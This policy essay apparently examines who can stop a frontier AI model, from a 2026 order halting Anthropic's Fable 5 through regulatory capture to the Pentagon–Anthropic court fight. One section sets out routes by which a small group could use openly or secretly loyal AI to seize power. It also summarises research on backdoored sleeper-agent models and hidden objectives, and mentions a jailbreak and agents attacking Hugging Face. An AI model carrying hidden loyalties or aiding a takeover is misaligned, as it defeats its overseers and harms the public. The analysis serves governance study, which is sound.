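| How can the developer object? | It could apply for a licence, but had no written reasons to answer | A written explanation, a way to get the restriction lifted and an appeal to another authority |
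| What does the public learn? | What the company, the press and officials' posts disclosed | Prompt notice of the restriction and the basis for it |

The entries about the letter's wording and the licence procedure come from Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, which is based on a leaked copy of the letter.

De Mooy wants the government to state its standard of proof, but doesn't say what that standard should be. One sensible standard would require more evidence the longer a stop lasts. A credible report from a competent tester could justify a three-day stop. To extend it, officials should have to show that the model gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere. After a few weeks, someone other than the official who issued the order should have to agree to continue it. ARI's plan would enforce part of this, because an emergency order would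 lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Under that plan, the Fable 5 order would have run out on Monday 15 June unless officials had taken their evidence to a judge.

Her proposal to allow a model's release once the deadline passes is right for a model that stays on the company's computers, because officials can still stop it if they find new evidence. It is wrong when the developer plans to publish the weights, since that can't be undone. Officials who have found a serious danger in such a model should get more time.

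Written reasons need not reveal secrets. Officials could describe the dangerous capability in a paragraph and show the technical evidence to a few company staff with security clearances. If an attack is under way, a 90-minute deadline might be fair, and officials could provide the description and evidence after the model is offline. Officials haven't publicly shown that anyone was using the jailbreak in an attack in June.

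When rules are unpublished, other companies also have to guess what might get them stopped. One person told Axios that the order created "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies wouldn't dare to defy the White House. That month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied but said government-approved access shouldn't become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

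### Users in other countries

The order treated a British hospital and a Chinese spy the same way. According to Reuters, Jimmy Goodrich, an expert at the University of California, objected that it even stopped Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. A second letter exempted the company's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

Politicians in allied countries were alarmed. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Carns probably overstated the immediate damage, since no hospital could have become dependent on Fable 5 in three days. The damage could have been far worse if the United States had withdrawn a model after a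 year of use.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, think the long-term damage is to allies' security. Defenders increasingly need frontier models to find flaws before attackers do. The order showed that Washington can take those models away without notice, published criteria or an initial exemption for allies. In most cases, users had no contractual remedy. Ordinary planning for a supplier's failure doesn't help much either, because Anthropic could provide the service but wasn't allowed to.

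An American order to stop a model may encourage allies to build their own models or use Chinese ones whose weights they can download, and Washington can't switch either of those off. Something similar happened with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

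Whether stopping a model is worthwhile depends partly on the Chinese alternatives. In July, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. It completed a full attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, whereas the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't have got the same results. Stopping a leading American model could therefore still deprive attackers of some capability, but less than it would have a year earlier.

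Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guaranteed access, though the history of Galileo suggests allies won't fully trust a guarantee. Simpler protections would still help. The government could exempt close allies unless the danger came from users there. A 2025 export rule did something similar by giving eighteen allies preferential treatment, but Trump rescinded it before its main obligations took effect. The government could also give hospitals and other essential services a few weeks to switch to another model. Willison's error message told him to use Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, which is a reasonable substitute for many tasks but not for the hardest cyber defence.

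### Other people who could stop a model

The Commerce Secretary isn't the only person with some power to stop a model. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Who | How fast they could act | What they would know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Hours | Whatever the company knows | Stopping costs the company money |
| Board of directors | Days | What managers show them | They depend on the managers they oversee |
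| Commerce Secretary, under export law | Hours | Tips from companies and classified evidence | Needn't publish reasons |
| European Commission | Weeks or months | Company documents and the results of its own tests | Can act only on the European market |
| Court | Days for an emergency order, often months for a full ruling | Whatever the two sides present | Somebody has to sue |

Amodei could have withdrawn Fable 5 on his own when officials first called. He had held back Mythos earlier in the year, so he wasn't opposed to stopping a model in principle, but he thought the officials were wrong. A chief executive is best placed to stop a model quickly when he agrees that it is dangerous, but someone else should have the last word when he disagrees.

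Boards have the legal power to overrule chief executives but can struggle to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and the board took him back within five days. Directors who blocked a lucrative launch could face the same kind of revolt, though the OpenAI dispute wasn't about stopping a particular model.

The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model has clearer legal limits than Lutnick's letter did. The Commission would probably have acted much more slowly in June, since it normally starts by asking for documents. The delay would have been appropriate in the case of Fable 5, if Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, but it would be dangerous in a real emergency.

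Courts are better at correcting a wrongful stop than at spotting a dangerous model, because outsiders rarely know enough to sue before an accident. Anthropic has had some success in court, where a judge threw out a Pentagon directive against its models, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026).

No one in the table combines speed, good information and independence from the company. A sensible rule would let either the company or a government agency impose a short stop on its own, but require an independent regulator or a judge to approve a longer one.

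### A public record of who can refuse

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every AI developer publicly answer three questions:

1. Which person inside the organisation can refuse, and which person is answerable for going ahead?
2. Which outsider reviews the decision, and what power does that outsider have in a disagreement?
3. What will the organisation do if AI systems produce new AI too quickly for people to review?

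A company's answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested in front of independent observers. If the company has never stopped anything, it should say so.

Under one proposal, companies would publish a "governance map" that lists who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent, who can overrule that person, and which body must be told. Each company would also keep a register of important decisions. For the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic would have recorded who supplied the safety evidence, who argued against the launch and what they said, who approved it, and whether the company could still reverse it. It would have added the outcome later. The public would see a summary that included the decision-maker's name. Critics' names would go to an independent supervisor but not to the public, so that junior employees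 could object without risking their careers.

To answer the third question, a company would publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. It would also say in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next major step. A growing gap between the two times would be a warning that the company is starting new models before it understands the old ones, though neither time shows that a model is safe.

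A company could do all this now without anyone's permission and without delaying its models. But publication alone wouldn't stop anything, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge. They want a later contract to let an outside supervisor halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level, and eventually a law to make the arrangement last. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor so that no company paid its own supervisor directly.

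The register would have been useful in June, especially if the government had kept one too. Lutnick's letter had a name, a date and a stop that worked, so it met three of the four requirements for a proper answer. It lacked the evidence, the objections and the reasons for overruling them, which the register is supposed to preserve. Officials could classify the details and still acknowledge that the record exists.

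The order was also an accidental test of Anthropic's ability to withdraw a model. The company cut off Willison 4 hours and 38 minutes after receiving the letter. Other developers could publish the result of a planned drill, which would be more useful than a promise that they can shut a model down. But those with the power to stop a model may not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

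### Two kinds of error

An overseer can err by stopping a safe model or by failing to stop a dangerous one. Failing to stop a dangerous model is usually worse, which is a good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, but it doesn't justify acting however weak the evidence is.

Suppose that stopping a model would cost its users and developer $1 billion, but would prevent $100 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. The stop is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. Now suppose attackers could do 95% of that harm with other models. The stop would then prevent only $5 billion of harm, so the chance would have to be above 20%. Anthropic's claim about weaker models is therefore very important. If those models could do everything the jailbroken Fable 5 could do, a stop would have prevented almost no harm, however alarming Amazon's report was.

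The same invented figures show how decision-makers can get it wrong. The first three rows assume that attackers have no good substitute.

| Who decides | Cost of stopping that they count | Prevented harm that they count | They stop the model if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everything | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| A company that would pay for a tenth of the harm | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
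| An official who ignores foreign users, who bear half the cost | $0.5 billion | $100 billion | 0.5% |
| Someone who counts everything, when attackers have substitutes | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20% |

Companies that govern themselves therefore tend not to stop dangerous models. In this example, a company facing a 5% chance of disaster would carry on when it should stop. Companies do sometimes stop anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because they care about their reputations and some of their leaders care about the risk.

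Security agencies are more likely to stop a safe model that is already on sale, because people blame them for attacks they could have prevented, while an unnecessary stop hurts companies and foreigners who can't vote. Ignoring the other models an attacker could use might lead to a larger mistake than ignoring foreigners, since agencies would stop a model at a 1% chance that it is dangerous when they should wait for 20%. But they may allow a dangerous model if they want it for their own operations or if its harms are unrelated to security.

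Public regulators may be too slow if the law requires them to prove danger before they can act, and companies will carry on in the meantime. If every model needs their permission, regulators may become too cautious, as drug regulators sometimes are, because a patient harmed by an approved drug gets more attention than one who died waiting for it. A citizens' assembly could decide beforehand how much risk justifies a short stop, but it couldn't decide an emergency case.

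Stopping safe models can also make dangerous ones harder to find. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its report led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best product. According to Herrera and Nolan, some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". A company that finds the next jailbreak may hesitate to tell officials if it expects them to ban the model before checking the finding. The Commerce Department could reduce that hesitation by publishing a review of the Fable 5 order that covers any tests it ran on weaker models and whether it would make the same decision again.

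## Which arrangement is easiest to abuse?

An overseer that stops a safe model may have made an honest mistake, or it may be helping a friend or punishing a critic. This section compares the arrangements by asking what the people in charge of each one could do if they used it for their own ends, and who would notice.

| Who oversees | What they could do for their own ends | Who would probably notice |
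|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Hide a danger to win a race, or keep the best model for themselves | Staff, and an embedded evaluator if there is one |
| Licensed auditors | Go easy on clients to keep their fees | A body that rechecks audits |
| A civilian regulator | Favour one company, or hold up its rival | The rival, the courts and legislators |
| The organisers of a citizens' assembly | Steer the members by choosing the question and the witnesses | Some members, and witnesses they left out |
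| Security agencies | Punish a critic, spy on citizens or keep a dangerous capability for their own use | Few people who could lawfully say so |

An assembly is probably the easiest to steer, but steering one that has no binding powers gains little. Security agencies are harder to abuse because misusing them takes more people, but the gains are far larger and secrecy laws keep most witnesses quiet, so they are the most worrying entry in the table. Company leaders are almost as worrying if no outsider sees the models they use internally.

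### How regulators get captured

Most abuse starts small, with regulatory capture, in which a regulator gets friendly with the firms it oversees and excuses their violations. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) explains why capture is so hard to prevent.

They begin with a game between a regulator and a polluting firm. The firm can comply or cheat, and the regulator can be flexible or strict. Both do well if the firm makes an honest effort and the regulator overlooks trivial breaches. In one example, which they borrow from the political scientist John Scholz, this removes 100 tons of sulphur from the air and costs the firm $2 million. But the firm could save money by cheating a flexible regulator, and the regulator could get slightly more from an honest firm by enforcing every rule. If the two meet only once, the firm cheats, the regulator enforces every rule, and both end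 up worse off than if they had cooperated. If they expect to meet again, both do better by cooperating, because each can punish the other next time.

Repeated meetings also make it easier to collude. An official and a company can slowly test each other's discretion, and a corrupt bargain benefits both of them year after year. A study of 96 Australian regulators found that they prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies or a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. All of these conditions would probably apply to an American regulator of frontier AI. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that healthy cooperation could produce the same pattern, so the study doesn't prove that such a regulator would be captured, but the risk would exist from the start.

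The usual ways to make collusion harder are to rotate inspectors and give them less discretion, but both also make cooperation harder. Rotating inspectors has the same drawback as rotating auditors, and detailed rules that limit their discretion may be out of date after the next model release.

Some influence over a regulator is also useful. If a company persuades officials to drop a pointless test but keeps running the useful ones, everyone gains. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture. Capture is harmful when the company cheats and the regulator tolerates it.

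### A third party at the table

Their solution, tripartism, gives a public-interest group three rights:

1. Information. The group and all its members can see everything the regulator sees.
2. A seat in negotiations. The group is present when the regulator and the firm make a deal.
3. Standing to enforce. The group can sue or prosecute the firm under the same law as the regulator.

Most Australian states had recently reformed workplace safety along these lines. Elected union representatives could go round a workplace with the government inspector, question both sides afterwards and read the inspector's report. If the inspector let a dangerous machine keep running, the union could take the case further itself.

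For frontier AI, a nonprofit would have the right to read a company's full incident report, attend the meeting where officials accepted a fix, and go to court if the fix was a sham. METR's access at Anthropic gives it much of the first right but neither of the others.

Letting public-interest groups take AI companies to court might make it unprofitable for a company to win over its regulator. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lenient decision is worth $50 million to a company, and winning over the regulator would cost $20 million in lobbying and favours. The company comes out $30 million ahead. If public-interest groups can also sue, the company has to win over every one of them, at another $20 million each. With one group, the company's gain falls to $10 million, and with two it loses $10 million. Each added group also makes it more likely that one of them can't be bought at any price,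 in which case the company has wasted its money on the others.

This depends on the groups being expensive to win over. If a company could win over a struggling nonprofit with a $1 million grant, adding that nonprofit would barely change the sum. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that rights aren't enough for a weak group and want the state to help pay for its technical advice. They would also accept groups with interests of their own, such as car rental companies, which could stand up for the quality of cars. In AI, an association of hospitals or banks might do this job well, since its members rely on the models and can afford experts.

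### Who guards the public-interest group?

A company or a political party can capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite would make the group easy to replace rather than appoint another watchdog, which somebody would then have to watch. The group's leaders may stay honest if rivals inside and outside it are waiting to take over, just as a village's only shop may keep its prices down if somebody could easily open another one.

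Rivals can expose a bad deal only if they know about it, so Ayres and Braithwaite want information about regulatory deals to be freely available to members of many groups. Information about factory smoke can be shared this way, but it is much harder to share a method of getting round a model's bioweapons safeguards, so their proposal works worst for the most dangerous information. Layered disclosure would at least let rivals see the terms of a deal.

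A group can also be too aggressive, because fighting a company attracts donors whom a quiet compromise might not. Ayres and Braithwaite think this happens mainly when regulators shut groups out, since a group that can't tell whether a firm is cheating has good reason to assume it is. They note that powerful unions in Australia and Sweden usually preferred practical gains to public battles.

The evidence for this is thin. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states was less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and bad enforcement may have caused the complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their own case as purely theoretical. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, argues that they don't take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. A trial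 with one group and one kind of decision, such as whether a company has properly fixed the cause of an incident, would be a sensible start.

### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a much worse kind of abuse, in which a small group uses AI to seize a country. Today that takes many people's help. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group might no longer need those people's consent.

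Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen, all of which apply to the head of a company as well as to a head of state.

| Route | A company's leader could | A head of state could |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that are openly loyal to one person | Replace the researchers and security staff who might raise the alarm | Replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order |
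| Secret loyalties | Train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later uses | Pressure a developer into adding one |
| Exclusive access to the best systems | Keep the strongest model and sell a weaker one | Take over the strongest model in a classified programme |

Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, lists three forms an AI-enabled takeover could take. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI systems against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The last may be the hardest to recognise because each step could look like ordinary government business.

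Researchers have tested parts of the argument about secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A year later, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. These tests were artificial, but they suggest that an inspector needs much more access than a customer has to find a hidden loyalty.

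The weakest step in the argument is the one from capable AI to control of a country. Generals have good reasons not to hand their authority to machines, and armies buy new technology slowly. No one has carried out a coup like this. But even an unlikely coup would deserve attention, because its effects might be permanent if it succeeded.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, have them audited for secret loyalties and share the models' capabilities with several outside parties. They also want governments to oversee AI projects more closely and buy AI for important systems from several suppliers. How well these measures work depends on who enforces them. An inspector who answers to the president could catch a disloyal company but would struggle to investigate the president. An evaluator whom a company can dismiss would likewise struggle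 to investigate that company's chief executive. So companies and governments each need an overseer they don't control.

### Should there be one Western project?

Some people worried about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) propose merging the Western projects into one. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, examines the case for a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

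One argument for merging is that companies on the same project would have less reason to cut corners to beat each other. They could also pool their computing power, which might give the United States a bigger lead over China and more of the time Aschenbrenner wanted for safety work. A single project would also have fewer security systems for a spy to break into, and more government help protecting them.

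Each of these benefits could shrink or disappear. China might respond with a merger of its own. A government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. The project would also be a more tempting target, and if it became big enough, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to attack than several smaller projects combined.

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would have too much power. No rival would have the expertise to expose its wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would work closely with the government, so the two would be less able to check each other. Lawmakers could write safeguards into the project's charter, but either lawmakers or the project could later abandon them. A company has a stronger reason to keep sharing its models if it has to sell them to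 keep up with competitors.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, but says it is very unsure. It thinks how well an arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt and sell models almost as good as its best. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

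Events since then support both sides. Forethought considered it "pretty feasible" to regulate the worst effects of a race between Western companies, but two years later Congress still hadn't passed a law to do so. On the other hand, Hugging Face spotted an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. If both had belonged to one secret project, the public might never have known. The objection about power seems stronger to anyone who thinks a government might misuse such a project, and in 2026 one developer accused the US government of misusing the powers it already had.

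### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. That September the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

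Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepted the military's right to make operational decisions but said his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The department replied that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

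Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a military can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a serious point, because a commander needs to know before a battle whether a model will refuse an order, and nobody elected Amodei to decide how the country fights.

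The government went well beyond finding another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days later he labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term usually applied to foreign adversaries. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Defence contractors were also banned from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

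Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The courts reached opposite conclusions (National Law Review, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, 2026, and *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026).

| Question | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the court review? | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and a designation under the narrower law | A designation under the broader law |
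| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, because that law is about sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Yes, because training Claude to refuse tasks "manipulates" how it works, whatever the motive |
| Was the government punishing criticism? | Yes | No, it was responding to the contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic have a right to be heard first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
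| Who won? | Anthropic, on nearly everything | The government, by two votes to one |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote it after the government had already taken two of the three measures she was reviewing. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could still get into its models through a back door after the military had installed them, a claim the government later dropped. Lin also noted that officials were discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos, which is odd if they suspected the company of sabotage.

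On motive, the appeals court reasonably noted that the department had put up with Anthropic's public advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed. Both courts could be partly right, since officials can be angry about both a contract and public criticism. But Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Its choice of a harsher, rarely used method makes Lin's account of the wider bans more convincing.

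On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court rules, the Pentagon's designation under the broader law stands.

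### How much leverage did the government have?

The government could hurt Anthropic quickly, but the company had to wait almost six months for a final judgment from either court. Anthropic estimates that it lost billions of dollars in business. The threat also affected contractors that had no part in the dispute, because they had to worry about their own government work.

The appeals court's reading of the law could give officials even more leverage. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that officials could now blacklist any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that developers train their models to refuse to help with a coup, but on the majority's reading, that training might itself make a developer a supply-chain risk.

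But the government didn't get what it had asked for, because Anthropic kept its two restrictions. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A company with plenty of other customers can refuse and stay in business. A smaller developer that relied on the Pentagon for half its revenue might have given in, and a single national project could hardly have refused.

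The dispute is also weak evidence about how security agencies would treat safety, because it concerned what the military could do with a product it was buying, not whether a model was safe to train or release. It does not prove that a company should have the last word on military uses, either. Congress could decide by law whether Anthropic's two restrictions should apply. That law would bind every supplier, and voters could punish the legislators responsible for it.

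Outsiders noticed this dispute because Trump and Hegseth announced their measures on social media and Anthropic could afford to sue. If an official had threatened a developer during a classified review, the developer might have had no public order to challenge.

### Dividing the rights

Abuse is harder when no single body holds all the rights. Baxter, writing about American financial regulators, thinks it implausible that one group of companies could capture all of them at once. But companies can exploit a divided system if they can choose their overseer. In 2007, for example, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which moved it to a regulator with a reputation for leniency. A better division gives each body a different right over every developer.

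**Cleared legislators or a public panel.** A few members of Congress, or citizens chosen by lot, could see the classified record and check whether officials were misusing it. The United States tried something similar after the attacks of September 2001, when the White House told only a few members of Congress about a warrantless wiretapping programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice-president in 2003 that he couldn't evaluate it properly because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff or outside experts. The public learned of the programme from a newspaper more than two years later.

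Members of an AI panel would therefore need both technical staff with the same clearances and a lawful way to warn the public. Legislators already have one, because the Constitution protects what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the secret Pentagon Papers into the official record. Ordinary citizens on a panel would need a law giving them similar protection. Briefings take time, so the panel should review urgent decisions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand.

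Different bodies can hold the power to inspect a model and the power to stop it. An inspector who can't stop a model has less power to threaten a company, and an official who can stop one shouldn't be able to choose all the evidence for that decision. In American aviation, similarly, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground aircraft. In the 1970s Congress made the Board fully independent of the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA.

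The current arrangements for AI fall well short of this separation. CAISI tests models, but it belongs to the department whose secretary signed the order against Fable 5. Michael wrote the memo that Lin dismantled, and he is now building the system through which companies will report their incidents to the Super Intelligence Force. Even if he handles every report fairly, a company that has quarrelled with the Pentagon will hesitate to report an incident to him. Separating inspection from the power to act does have a drawback. An inspector who sees an attack beginning has to convince somebody else to act, who may be slow or disagree.

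Suppose an honest regulator would approve a justified stop 90% of the time and an unjustified one 10% of the time. The table shows what happens when two such regulators decide independently and both must agree to a stop.

| Rule | Justified stops that go ahead | Unjustified stops that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 90% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 1% |
| Either can act alone | 99% | 19% |

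Requiring both bodies to agree almost eliminates unjustified stops, but nearly doubles the share of dangerous models that get through, from 10% to 19%. It can also be slow, since a stop takes six days if each body needs three and the second waits for the first. As the Fable 5 case suggested, a short stop should be easier to order than a long one. If either body could order a stop for a few days but both had to agree to extend it, someone in one body who wanted to punish a company for months would need an accomplice in the other.

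The 1% figure depends on the two bodies being independent. If the same president can dismiss the heads of both, that president may be able to secure both approvals. The second body also needs its own evidence. American officials can begin emergency surveillance of a suspected spy at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court usually hears only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in court-approved applications to monitor a former adviser to Trump's campaign.

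Two bodies can also deadlock. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, of which one party can hold at most three, and it needs four votes for most decisions. It often deadlocks, which usually means that nobody is punished. An AI law would have to specify what happens in a deadlock. If the model goes back on sale, a company needs to win over only one of the two bodies, and if the stop continues, an official with a grudge needs to win over only one to keep the model off the market. The law could give a judge with access to the evidence a week or so to break the tie.
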